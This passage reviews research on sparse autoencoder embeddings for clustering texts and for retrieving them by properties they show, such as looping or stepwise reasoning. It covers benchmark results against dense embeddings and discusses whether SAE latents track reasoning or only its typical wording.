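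Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, using labels from a different source. Both SAEs could group the paragraphs by different properties, though some properties produced cleaner groups than others. The result therefore doesn't depend on a 70-billion-parameter reader model or on Goodfire's labels.

Because a language model wrote the paragraphs, this task is easier than most real ones. A model asked for a positive, narrative paragraph about the future of health care will probably make all of those qualities obvious. Real texts are often ambiguous or mixed, and the same method failed to recover the sentiment labels of real tweets.

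### How maths solutions are written

GSM8K is a collection of school-level maths word problems with written solutions. Jiang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the solutions into three groups using the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". For comparison, they grouped the same solutions with text-embedding-3-large and with Instructor-Large, which they instructed to represent the step-by-step reasoning style.

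| Embedding | Group, in short | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed | 41.7% | −16.0 |
| Dense | Costs, purchases and change | 93.8% | −45.9 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 98.1% | −22.4 |
| Instructor-Large | Time and duration | 51.5% | −15.0 |
| Instructor-Large | Money | 97.8% | −40.1 |
| Instructor-Large | Counting objects | 87.9% | −21.6 |
| SAE | Steps with "First" and "Then" | 75.3% | −2.36 |
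| SAE | Reasons with "so" and "since" | 54.8% | −4.22 |
| SAE | Direct calculations in sequence | 73.1% | −4.26 |

The dense embedding and Instructor-Large found nearly the same three subjects, despite the instruction. The SAE groups mix these subjects. For example, a solution about pills and a solution about money can both belong to the first SAE group if they mark their steps with "First" and "Then".

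With each group weighted equally, mean accuracy is 67.7% for the SAE embedding, compared with 77.9% for the dense embedding and 79.1% for Instructor-Large. All three are far above the 33% expected from random choices, so the SAE groups do reflect something a reader can recognise from the descriptions. But the judging model assigned almost half of the solutions in the "so" and "since" group to other groups, probably in part because many solutions mix styles and both the method and the judging model have to choose one.

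The z-scores support the claim that the groups are new, with some qualifications. The dense groups come from the same embedding that the measure uses, so they were bound to look well separated in it. Scores for groups of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, because larger random sets vary less. A random set would also very rarely score −4, so the dense embedding does encode these styles slightly. It encodes the subjects much more strongly, and the dense clustering didn't pick up the styles.

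Filtering made the groups clearer, but Nick and Lily found similar ones using all the latents. This may be because GSM8K solutions all do arithmetic in a few short sentences, so differences in wording could account for much of the difference between their latents. In a collection that ranged from recipes to court rulings, subject would probably have more influence.

### Film summaries

Short plot summaries from the film database IMDb vary much more in subject, but the full SAE embedding still didn't group them by genre. Jiang and colleagues divided the summaries into five groups, and the groups' descriptions are mostly about how the summaries begin. Summaries in one group start with "A" or "An", and those in others start with "The story of", the main character's name, or the setting or period. The dense embedding produced groups such as war stories, crime thrillers, and science fiction and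 fantasy adventures.

A user may therefore need to filter out features other than topic. For someone interested in how the summaries portray their characters, the opening words would be as distracting as the genre. Jiang and colleagues' binarised vectors may strengthen this effect, because a latent that is active only on the opening "A" counts as much as one that tracks the entire plot.

With the latents filtered by "how the characters are described", the SAE embedding produced different groups. Given a similar instruction, Instructor-Large still grouped the summaries largely by genre and plot, with groups such as war films, crime thrillers and unlikely romances. Its accuracy ranged from 34.0% for the war films to 87.2% for dramas about a man's personal journey or crisis, so even familiar kinds of film can be hard to recover from a one-line description. The experiment shows that selecting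 different latents changes the basis of the grouping. It is weaker evidence that the new groups are correct, because nobody has established the correct categories for how a summary describes its characters.

### Do the groups reflect reasoning or wording?

The descriptions of the GSM8K groups name specific words, such as "First" and "so". The selected latents may be responding to those words, and the groups may have little to do with reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument and experimental evidence that latents which seem to track reasoning often respond to its typical phrases.

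The theoretical argument starts from a simplified activation vector for a piece of reasoning:

x = c v + r g

The direction v represents a cue that most reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and c is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spreads evenly over m other directions and has an average squared length of 1, and r is its strength. Suppose that an SAE has a latent for each of these directions, all at right angles, and chooses its code a to minimise

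‖x − W a‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where λ sets the penalty on activation. The best code then moves every entry λ/2 closer to zero, and any entry smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

If c = r = 1, λ/2 = 0.3 and m = 100, the cue has a single entry of 1, which shrinks to 0.7. The rest of the reasoning is just as strong overall, but it is spread over 100 entries that are typically around 0.1, so almost all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies less than 0.3% of this part's squared length remains on average. They also prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the largest latents, which is close to how the Goodfire SAE works.

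By this argument, an SAE could favour cues even when the activations contain much more. The argument depends on the cue having one stable direction and the reasoning having none. If a kind of reasoning, such as checking an answer, had its own stable direction, an SAE could keep that too. Ma and colleagues present the model as a motivation for their experiments, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

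Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each one, they picked the 100 latents whose maximum activation differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. They then took a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly, usually three, and inserted them into the web text at the beginning, scattered throughout or in place of other words. They also tried short phrases. If a latent tracks reasoning, a few inserted tokens shouldn't activate it much.

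Between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning latents responded to insertions of a few words. This range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues classified each latent by the insertion with the strongest effect, which raises the percentages. Even so, 23% to 66% of the latents responded strongly, by at least 0.8 standard deviations, in the 14 combinations they focus on.

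For the latents that didn't respond, the researchers used a more flexible test on up to 20 per combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, proposed a pattern that might activate each latent. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The text without reasoning counted against the latent if its activation exceeded half of the highest value seen on the reasoning texts. The paraphrases counted against it if its activation stayed below 5% of that value. The model had up to ten attempts, and none of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

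In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B while it answered difficult maths and science questions. Accuracy never rose, and in the worst case fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. They don't treat this as strong evidence, because earlier work had raised scores on such tests with simple wording changes that don't engage reasoning.

These latents failed a strict test, which requires a latent to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on text that merely sounds like reasoning, and be largely unaffected by paraphrasing. A latent could fail on adversarial texts and still separate most ordinary texts correctly. The results also concern individual latents, whereas the GSM8K grouping used 500 together, and Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Still, combining hundreds of latents that each respond to a phrase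 could just capture the wording in more detail. Binarising makes this more likely, because a single "First" anywhere in a solution can switch a latent from 0 to 1.

The two papers also address different questions. Ma and colleagues ask whether a latent represents a language model's own reasoning. People wrote the GSM8K solutions and Llama only processed them, so the groups can't show how Llama reasons. At most, they show how the reasoning in the written solutions works, and detecting typical phrases isn't enough to show that.

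The GSM8K result shows that SAE embeddings can separate solutions by how they present their steps, without labelled examples and without simply grouping them by subject. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether one chatbot explains its answers more explicitly than another. It doesn't show that solutions in different groups use different strategies. A solution that includes "First find the number of pills per day, then multiply by the number of days" and one that just gives 3 × 7 = 21 would probably land in different groups, even though their reasoning is identical.

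It is also unclear how much of this grouping needs an SAE. Jiang and colleagues compared their GSM8K groups with those from dense and instruction-tuned embeddings, but counting "first", "then", "so" and "since" might recover much of the same division with very little computation. The SAE would still have the advantage that nobody had to choose those words beforehand. A researcher could test whether the groups reflect more than connecting words by rewriting each solution with the same steps but different connecting words, then clustering the rewritten versions. The GSM8K groups would mainly reflect connecting words if most solutions changed groups along with them, and something about the steps themselves if most stayed where they were.

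## Do the groups hold up on mixed collections and known categories?

Jiang and colleagues also clustered three collections much more varied than GSM8K, this time using every latent. The collections were prompts that people sent to chatbots on the ChatbotArena website, the chatbots' responses, and documents from the Pile. The SAE groups had about the same median accuracy as groups from a dense embedding, but their scores varied more from group to group.

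### Chat messages and web documents

With 50 descriptions to choose from, a judging model that picked at random would be right about 2% of the time. For each collection and method, Jiang and colleagues list ten example groups, one picked at random from each tenth of the accuracy ranking. The examples give a rough idea of the spread (the middle score is the average of the fifth and sixth):

| Collection | Embedding | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
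|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Dense | 6% | 45% | 94% |
| Prompts | SAE | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Responses | Dense | 3% | 36% | 99% |
| Responses | SAE | 1% | 35% | 100% |
| The Pile | Dense | 12% | 53% | 97% |
| The Pile | SAE | 0% | 48% | 100% |

The SAE's middle score is lower each time, but ten groups per collection are too few to show that it really does worse.

The SAE groups with perfect scores are narrow and easy to recognise: prompts asking for films similar to a video game, responses that identify capital cities, and descriptions of animal species. "Single-topic prompts" scored 9%, which is unsurprising because the description fits almost any prompt. The dense embedding also produced weak groups, such as debates about the best athlete (17%). Some SAE groups depend on language or format, like requests for a poem in German (18%). Most are about a subject or a task, and Jiang and colleagues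 say their descriptions resemble those of the dense groups. On varied collections, an SAE embedding doesn't group texts by style unless the user filters its latents.

The SAE group for simple "What is the capital of" questions scored 0%, although its description could hardly be clearer. Perhaps the description fits only a few central examples, or another group's description fits the same questions better. The Pile has a likely case of such overlap. One SAE group is described as "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input" and another as "Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs". They scored 0% and 33%. A judge that has to choose between two near-synonyms will often choose the wrong one, even if every text is grouped with similar texts. (The odd phrase "user input" for web documents may come from Goodfire's labels, which were based on chat data.)

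Better descriptions might help. In a similar test on 64 groups, *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports 56% accuracy, compared with 1.6% by chance. The model that wrote those descriptions was also given texts from the nearest groups and instructed to state what each group included and excluded. That test used different texts, so its score isn't directly comparable with those above.

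### How far to trust a language model's verdict

High accuracy shows that the judging model can use a description to recognise a group's texts. It doesn't show that people could do the same, particularly because the same model probably wrote the descriptions and applied them. Jiang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for most such work.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on a related task. Each person read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group, named the category, and rated how well seven more documents fitted it. The groups came from Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. Llama 3.3 70B had a 57% chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen person's ratings on Wikipedia and a 66% chance on the bills. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 22% and 30%. A strong model can therefore stand in for one person when judging individual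 documents, at least when the groups are topics. Models were less reliable at ranking the groups by quality. The correlations between their rankings and people's were mostly below 0.5, although individual people did no better.

People also disagree more about some groups than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Hoyle and colleagues measured 0.80 for groups based on Wikipedia's own categories, but 0.31 to 0.37 for groups that three topic-modelling methods found in the bills. They point out that disagreement is a strong sign of a poor group, and that using one model in place of one person can't reveal it. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people rated how coherent clusters of claims were, and their ratings correlated at just 0.44.

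Acceptance rates also depend on what people are asked to do. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports that people accepted a language model's theme for about 90% of posts from the social network Bluesky. Accepting one proposed theme is much easier than picking the right description out of 50, so the 90% figure doesn't mean those groups were twice as good as the ones from ChatbotArena.

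Even when the judge is reliable, an accuracy score doesn't show whether an error came from the judge or the clustering. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 looked for the one sentence in five that came from a different group. Some of the errors were GPT-4.1's fault. In another case, the clustering was at fault because it had grouped sentences with opposite sentiments about the same topic, and GPT-4.1 picked a genuine member of the group whose sentiment was opposite to the others'.

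### Tweets with known labels

When texts have known categories, clusters can be checked without a judge. Jiang and colleagues tried two collections of tweets, one labelled by sentiment and the other by emotion. No combination of request and number of latents they tried recovered the labels well. The general-purpose dense embeddings failed too. Models fine-tuned for sentiment or emotion did well, but they had been trained to distinguish the relevant differences.

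The SAE's failure is unlikely to be due to one poorly chosen setting, since Jiang and colleagues tried several and could check the results against the labels. Someone exploring an unlabelled collection couldn't check their results this way.

Their proposed explanation is that an SAE may have many more latents for one emotion than for another. Here are four invented tweets, with only their emotion latents:

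| Tweet | Active latent |
|---|---|
| A: "The house is so quiet without him" | grief |
| B: "Everyone has plans tonight except me" | loneliness |
| C: "Wait, she actually won?" | surprise |
| D: "Did not see that coming" | surprise |

C and D have a Jaccard similarity of 1. A and B are both sad but share no latents, so their similarity is 0, the same as between a sad tweet and a surprised one.

Spectral clustering then has no links to keep the sad tweets together. It can separate A from the other three without breaking any links, just as it can separate A and B from C and D. With many tweets of each kind, it might put the grieving ones in one group and the lonely ones in another with the surprised ones. Short texts probably make this worse, because they activate fewer latents and so are less likely to share one. Jiang and colleagues suggest the imbalance only as a possible cause. A simple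 first check would be to count the selected latents for each emotion.

### Would merging or weighting latents help?

An obvious remedy is to give some latents more weight. If w is a latent's weight, a weighted Jaccard similarity is

J_w(A, B) = (sum of w over latents active in both) / (sum of w over latents active in either)

Weighting alone doesn't help A and B, because they share no latent and the numerator is zero whatever the weights. It helps only if the dictionary also has a broad sadness latent that is active on both tweets. Their similarity would then be 1/3 with equal weights, and 3/5 if the broad latent had three times the weight of the others. Such latents may well exist in large dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found broad and specific features together in large SAEs trained on two embedding models. But the weights would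 have to favour common latents, and search formulas such as BM25 usually favour rare ones. Those formulas would give grief and loneliness more weight and make the two tweets less similar.

Merging works even without a broad latent. If a single "sadness" entry replaces "grief" and "loneliness" and is active whenever either of them is, A and B have a similarity of 1. Separating the sad tweets from the surprised ones is then the only split that breaks no links.

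The difficulty is deciding which latents to merge. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merge them into topics automatically. They train SAEs with 3,072 latents on document embeddings and learn which words tend to appear in documents where each latent is active. They then average the vectors of each latent's words and use k-means to merge latents with similar averages. To test the merged topics, they asked a language model to spot an unrelated word mixed in with five from the same topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. Chance is about 17%.

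Merging can therefore produce coherent topics, but this test doesn't show whether it would recover emotions. Word vectors often place opposites such as "happy" and "sad" close together, because people use them in similar contexts. Merging by word vectors could therefore combine emotions that a user wants to separate. Comparing the latents' labels using a dense embedding carries a similar risk.

A softer option is to leave the latents separate and count related ones as partial matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses soft matching to compare whole dictionaries, and a similar calculation could compare documents. If grief and loneliness counted as a 0.6 match, A and B would have a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0. Another option is to change the SAE's training. *C²R* (2026) proposes penalizing redundant latents, but grief and loneliness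 are different things, so an SAE could reasonably keep a latent for each.

A user could also have a language model sort the selected latents into a fixed list of emotions. That would avoid merging opposites, but the user would have to know the categories in advance, and clustering is largely meant to discover them.

### Company descriptions and stock returns

Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAE groups against data from outside the text, the companies' stock returns. They grouped companies separately for each year, using the company descriptions in 27,888 annual reports that US-listed companies filed between 1996 and 2020. The share prices of similar businesses should tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured the average correlation between the monthly returns of companies in the same group.

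The reader model was Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE of 131,072 latents. Molinari and colleagues summed each latent's activations over each company's description, then reduced the result to 4,000 numbers with principal component analysis, which combines latents that tend to vary together. Long descriptions suit this merging because related latents have room to appear in the same text. They then linked the companies into a network with the smallest possible total distance and cut every link longer than a threshold. Companies that remained connected formed a group.

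| Grouping | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE | 0.359 |
| SIC codes (standard US industry codes) | 0.231 |
| SBERT embedding | 0.219 |
| PaLM-gecko embedding | 0.219 |
| BERT embedding | 0.198 |
| 12 broad industry sectors | 0.187 |
| All companies together | 0.161 |

Molinari and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise this correlation over part of the data, which could have inflated the result. In a stricter test, they chose each year's threshold using only the previous five years, and the average correlation from 2001 to 2020 was still about 0.39.

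The comparison with dense embeddings is less convincing because the method differed as well as the embedding. Molinari and colleagues compressed the dense vectors differently, then used spectral clustering to form 10, 27 or 49 groups. They didn't match the SAE groups to these in number or size. Every group counts equally in a year's average, so many small groups of near-identical companies could raise the score, and loosening the SAE's threshold did lower it towards 0.161. Small groups are probably not the whole explanation, since SIC codes also divide companies finely. Running both kinds of embedding through the same clustering method, with groups of similar size, would show how much of the gain comes from the SAE.

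They also simulated trading on pairs of shares from the same group, ignoring trading costs. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 12.18 for the SAE groups and 10.57 for PaLM-gecko. With the stricter threshold, the SAE ratio fell to 9.69, so the trading results don't clearly favour the SAE.

A drawback of combining latents is that the 4,000 new dimensions have no names. To explain a group, Molinari and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero before the compression and measured how much the distances within the group changed. In the median group, about 5% of the latents accounted for at least half of the total effect.

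### Which grouping is correct?

Stock returns are a good test for an investor who wants companies with similar businesses. A regulator looking for companies that describe their risks evasively would need a different test, because two evasive companies might sell completely different things. In *Clustering: Science or Art?*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that people should always judge a clustering by its intended use, and that it is hopeless to look for one algorithm that is best for every purpose.

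Even when people agree on which property to group by, there may be no natural boundary between groups. *Clustering* (2018) gives the example of points spaced closely along a long line. Keeping neighbours together puts all the points in one group, even though the two ends are far apart. Tweets that range from mild disappointment to despair pose the same problem. One person might want a single group for sadness and another might want three, and both could be right.

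This is a reasonable defence of the untargeted groups from ChatbotArena and the Pile, since nobody had said what those groups should capture. It is weaker for the tweets, where Jiang and colleagues chose latents specifically to recover sentiment and emotion, so the labels were a fair test of whether the groups did that.

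## How can texts be found by a property they show but do not state?

Property-based retrieval, as Jiang and colleagues call it, ranks texts by an attribute they show, such as hedging, instead of by their subject. For example, a search for sad tweets can rank two tweets near the top even if one activates a latent for grief and the other a latent for loneliness, because each tweet is compared only with the request and both latents can count as signs of sadness. Clustering can separate the same two tweets because it compares them with each other.

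Texts that show a property are hard to find because they usually don't mention it. A flattering answer rarely contains the word "flattery", and a text that does is probably about flattery.

### A text about loops and a text in a loop

Language models sometimes get stuck and repeat the same words over and over. Jiang and colleagues searched a collection of chatbot responses for this fault. Their query described a response that is repetitive, seems stuck in a loop or gives the same information several times. These were the top results from three methods:

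| Rank | Dense embedding | Dense embedding with example phrases | SAE embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remark about a model's context memory becoming corrupted | "Grass is green." | French text that keeps repeating "de la peur" |
| 2 | A comparison of two models with similar abilities | "Apple, pear, dog, house, apple." | A recipe that lists the same ingredients again and again |
| 3 | A remark about a "recurrent feature" | A numbered list with "a" on every line | A list of albums that repeats one title |

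The first method compared the query with each response using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It returned texts about models, memory and recurrence, which are close to the query in subject.

The second method adds query expansion, in which a language model first writes phrases that might appear in a matching text. One of these phrases repeated "The sky is blue" several times. The search returned "Grass is green," which has a similar subject but doesn't repeat anything. The third result was repetitive, though, so expansion did get closer to the property.

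All three SAE results repeat themselves, and the first is in a different language from the query. The three highest-ranked latents all have labels about a model stuck in a repetitive loop. Llama may have such latents because it learned to predict the next token, and recognising a loop helps it predict that the earlier text will be repeated.

A second query, for responses that set out their reasoning in clear steps, gave a less clear-cut result. Jiang and colleagues observe that the responses found through expansion tend to contain phrases like "step by step reasoning", while the SAE method doesn't rely on them. But one of the top SAE results has the heading "Thought Process" and mentions "careful reasoning", so it also states the property. Another shows reasoning, but the reasoning is nonsense. It applies a made-up formula to a puzzle about siblings and concludes that the answer is a brother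 named Benjamin.

### From a query to a score

The search has three steps, the second of which is optional:

1. As in targeted clustering, a dense embedding model selects the latents whose labels are closest to the query.
2. A language model reads the selected labels, removes the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest.
3. The program adds up each document's activations on the remaining latents, giving some latents more weight than others.

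The second step matters because a label can have a similar subject to the query without being useful. Jiang and colleagues tell the language model that a feature is relevant if it is likely to appear in a text that fits the query. For a search for sarcastic texts, the model should therefore rank a latent for definitions of sarcasm low or remove it. Skipping this step reduces computation but makes the search slightly less accurate. Since the labels are readable, a user could also choose and rank the latents by hand.

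If aᵢ(d) is document d's highest activation on latent i, and wᵢ is that latent's weight, the score is

score(d) = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(d)

The weights depend on a temperature, T, which Jiang and colleagues varied from 0.01 to 1.5. They describe the score as a weighted sum but give no formula for the weights. The documentation for their software toolkit, *InterpEmbed*, describes a function that finds the top documents for a single latent but no way to combine several latents.

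In machine learning, a temperature usually belongs to a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If rᵢ is the relevance of latent i to the query, the softmax weights are

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

This may not be the exact formula that Jiang and colleagues used, but it shows what a temperature does. Here are the weights for three latents with invented relevances:

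| Relevance | T = 0.01 | T = 0.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.993 | 0.419 | 0.345 |
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.322 |

At the lowest temperature, almost all the weight goes to the top latent. At the highest, the three latents count almost equally.

For example, a looping response might have activations of 0, 4 and 3 on the three latents, while a normal response has a stray activation of 1 on the first latent only. At T = 0.01, the looping response scores 0.03 and the normal one 0.99, so the search wrongly ranks the normal response higher. At T = 0.2, they score 2.07 and 0.42, so the looping response correctly ranks higher.

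In the benchmark, a temperature of T = 0.01 did badly in every collection. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a search has to combine several latents, because the labels are imprecise and each latent covers only a narrow property. For example, the top three latents for the loop query have nearly identical labels, but each probably responds to somewhat different loops. A very high temperature has the opposite problem, because latents that barely fit the query count almost as much as those that fit it well.

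The best temperature varied between collections, and was higher for chatbot responses and the Pile. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE has more good latents to combine for these texts because its training data consisted of chats. This is plausible for the responses, but it doesn't explain why a higher temperature also helped with the Pile but not with users' chat prompts.

A weighted sum has two other weaknesses. Some latents typically have larger activations than others, so they can dominate the score even with a modest weight, unless the program rescales the activations first. The sum also can't require several properties at once. In a search for sarcastic apologies, a text with a very strong activation for apology and none for sarcasm could outrank a text with moderate activations for both.

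### Measuring a ranking with average precision

To compare search methods, Jiang and colleagues measure how close to the top each one places the relevant texts. Precision at rank k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Average precision takes this value at the rank of every relevant text and averages the results:

AP = (1/|R|) Σ (relevant texts in the first k results) / k

R is the set of relevant texts, and the sum runs over the ranks k at which a relevant text appears. Suppose a collection has two relevant texts and a search places them at ranks 1 and 3. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If they were at ranks 2 and 3, the average precision would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. Both searches find the two relevant texts in the first three results, but the first scores higher because it places one at rank 1 instead of rank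 2.

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all the queries on a collection. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores roughly the share of texts that are relevant, so a property found in a tenth of the texts gives about 0.1 by chance. Because this share can differ between collections, it is fair to compare two methods' scores on the same collection but not one method's scores on different collections.

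### Six collections and their queries

The benchmark has six collections of 10,000 texts each:

- prompts that people sent to chatbots on ChatbotArena
- chatbots' responses from the same site
- reasoning traces, the working that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answers
- documents from the Pile
- abstracts of biology papers
- short stories from the website Reddit

Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries by hand for each collection, choosing properties that someone working with such texts might care about. One query for the prompts describes attempts to trick a model into disabling its safety filters. Two queries for the reasoning traces describe admitting a lack of information and spotting a trap in the problem. One query for the stories describes a cheerful tone amid dark events.

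Other queries are closer to ordinary subject searches, such as those for abstracts that mention clinical trials or for stories set in an oppressive world. The benchmark therefore tests both properties that texts state and properties they show without stating.

A language model processed each text with a batch of queries and labeled each query 1 if it applied to the text and 0 if it did not. These labels define which texts are relevant, so MAP measures agreement with the judging model. People would also disagree about some properties, such as empathy.

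Jiang and colleagues compared their method with six others:

| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compares the query with each text using text-embedding-3-large |
| Gemini | Does the same with Google's gemini-embedding-001 in its retrieval mode |
| Qwen | Uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B with an instruction to retrieve texts that have the property |
| BM25 with expansion | Has a language model list likely keywords, then matches words |
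| OpenAI with expansion | Has a language model write example phrases, searches for each one and merges the rankings |
| Gemini with expansion | Does the same with Gemini embeddings |

Each method ranked the entire collection. The expansion methods used between 1 and 20 phrases. For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave each method the setting with the best average MAP over the six collections. This was 18 phrases for OpenAI with expansion and T = 0.2 for the SAE. Choosing settings on the same queries used for evaluation makes both scores slightly too optimistic, but it gives neither method an obvious advantage.

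### Results

OpenAI with expansion was the strongest of the six alternatives. This table gives its MAP, that of the SAE method and that of a combination of the two:

| Collection | SAE | OpenAI with expansion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.470 |
| Responses | 0.418 | 0.373 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
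| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 | 0.496 |

The SAE method did better than a dense embedding with query expansion on responses, reasoning traces and short stories, and worse on prompts. The differences on the Pile and the biology abstracts are too small to matter. Jiang and colleagues say in their abstract that SAE embeddings outperform dense embeddings at property-based retrieval, which is true for half the collections when the dense embedding uses query expansion.

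Even the larger gaps depend on which queries the benchmark includes. The SAE's average precision was as much as 0.575 higher than the other method's on one prompt query and 0.609 lower on another. With 30 to 50 queries, one result of that size moves the average by 0.01 to 0.02. A few more queries that the SAE handles well could close the 0.05 gap on prompts.

Its largest lead was on reasoning traces, perhaps because taking the maximum preserves brief events in long texts. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this by searching with another kind of pooling.

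Retrieval also depends on the SAE's training data and labels. Jiang and colleagues relabelled all the latents using examples from the Pile and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and retrieval improved on the collections that resembled those examples. When they repeated the benchmark with Google's Gemma models, wider SAEs did better than narrower ones.

### Combining two rankings

The SAE method and the dense embedding tend to put different relevant texts near the top, so each can make up for some of the other's misses. A common way to merge rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which in its usual form gives each text the score

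1/(60 + rank in the first list) + 1/(60 + rank in the second list)

A text that ranks 10th in both lists scores 2/70 = 0.029, while one that ranks first in one list and 1,000th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/1,060 = 0.017. The formula uses only ranks, so it doesn't matter that one method produces cosines and the other sums of activations. It favours texts that both methods rank fairly high, though a text that only one method finds can still appear high in the merged list.

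Combining the two methods gave a higher MAP than either alone in five of the six collections. On prompts, the combination reached 0.470 even though the SAE method was the weaker of the two, so adding a weaker method can still help.

On reasoning traces, the combination scored 0.396, slightly below the 0.409 of the SAE method alone. The dense embedding was at its weakest there, and its mistakes probably displaced good results because the two rankings had equal weight. Giving the SAE ranking more weight might help, but a user would need some queries with known answers to choose the weight.

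Someone who only reads the first page of results may care more about the top ten than about the whole ranking. This table shows the percentage of the top ten that was relevant, before and after a language model reordered the first 50 results:

| Collection | SAE | OpenAI with expansion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 70.6 → 87.6 | 82.0 → 93.4 | 88.8 → 92.0 |
| Responses | 76.4 → 88.4 | 72.2 → 90.4 | 84.2 → 93.4 |
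| Reasoning traces | 62.7 → 61.3 | 52.7 → 56.3 | 63.0 → 63.3 |
| The Pile | 83.2 → 93.4 | 74.0 → 92.4 | 89.8 → 95.6 |
| Biology abstracts | 77.3 → 88.7 | 81.7 → 91.0 | 86.3 → 92.7 |
| Short stories | 85.6 → 95.0 | 75.0 → 90.6 | 89.0 → 96.2 |

Before reordering, the SAE method had a clear lead on the Pile, even though the two methods had almost the same MAP there. After reordering, most differences between the methods were small. Choosing the better search method therefore matters less when a language model reorders the results, at least if the property is common enough for the first 50 results to contain ten good ones.

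Reordering the first 50 results barely changes MAP. On responses, for example, it raises the SAE method's score from 0.418 to 0.428. If 1,000 of the 10,000 texts are relevant, the first 50 results contain at most 5% of them, and reordering can't add the rest. Someone who wants every example of a fault, not just a few good ones, still depends on the first search.

### Which queries gained and which lost

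The averages hide very large differences between queries. These are some of the biggest gains and losses, using the best settings for each collection:

| Collection | Property in the query | Top latent's label, in short | OpenAI with expansion | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mixes languages | User's turn in a multi-language conversation | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Prompts | Includes emojis | Emojis that express emotion | 0.066 | 0.480 |
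| Responses | Is stuck in a loop | Model stuck in a repetitive loop | 0.129 | 0.532 |
| Reasoning traces | Pictures the problem | Creating mental images | 0.192 | 0.667 |
| Prompts | Asks for a story | Requests for creative writing | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Prompts | Asks for a joke | Discussion of or requests for humour | 0.860 | 0.443 |
| Responses | Is brief | Instructions to be brief | 0.657 | 0.434 |
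| The Pile | Uses angry language | Hostile actions in progress | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Short stories | Has an AI character | AI as a technology or concept | 0.579 | 0.267 |

Language switching is hard to capture with example phrases. A phrase that mixes English and Spanish is close to other texts in English and Spanish, but it may be far from a prompt that mixes Russian and German. A latent that responds to the switch itself can find both kinds of text. Emojis pose a different problem, because one emoji hardly changes what a long prompt is about. The emoji can still strongly activate a latent where it appears.

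When a query fails, the top latent's label often doesn't quite fit it. The label "requests for creative writing" covers poems and speeches as well as stories. A latent for instructions to be brief is unlikely to be active on a brief answer, since the instruction is in the prompt. A latent for AI as a technology or concept might not be active on a story in which a robot falls in love. Jiang and colleagues list only the top latent for each of these queries, but the score also includes others, so a poor top label may not fully explain the failures.

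Requests for stories and jokes are also unusually easy for the rival method to find. They state what the user wants, and people tend to word them in similar ways, such as "Write a story about" or "Tell me a joke". A language model can guess this wording, so searching for it works well.

Some results don't fit the division between properties that texts state and properties that they show. The SAE method did much better on stories about time travel (0.721 against 0.386), even though time travel is a subject, and much worse on angry language, which is a tone. Whether the dictionary has latents that closely match the query seems to predict performance better.

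Retrieval can still be poor when a latent's label matches the query. On the Pile, the top latent for the sexually explicit text query was labelled as erotic narrative, but average precision was only 0.063, compared with 0.436 for OpenAI with expansion. Goodfire removed many harmful features, which may have left too few latents for this property.

Latents have readable labels, unlike the dimensions of a dense embedding, so a user can anticipate some of these failures. If a search for brief answers selects latents about instructions to be brief, the user can remove them or switch to example phrases before reading any results.

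### Harder tests from 2026

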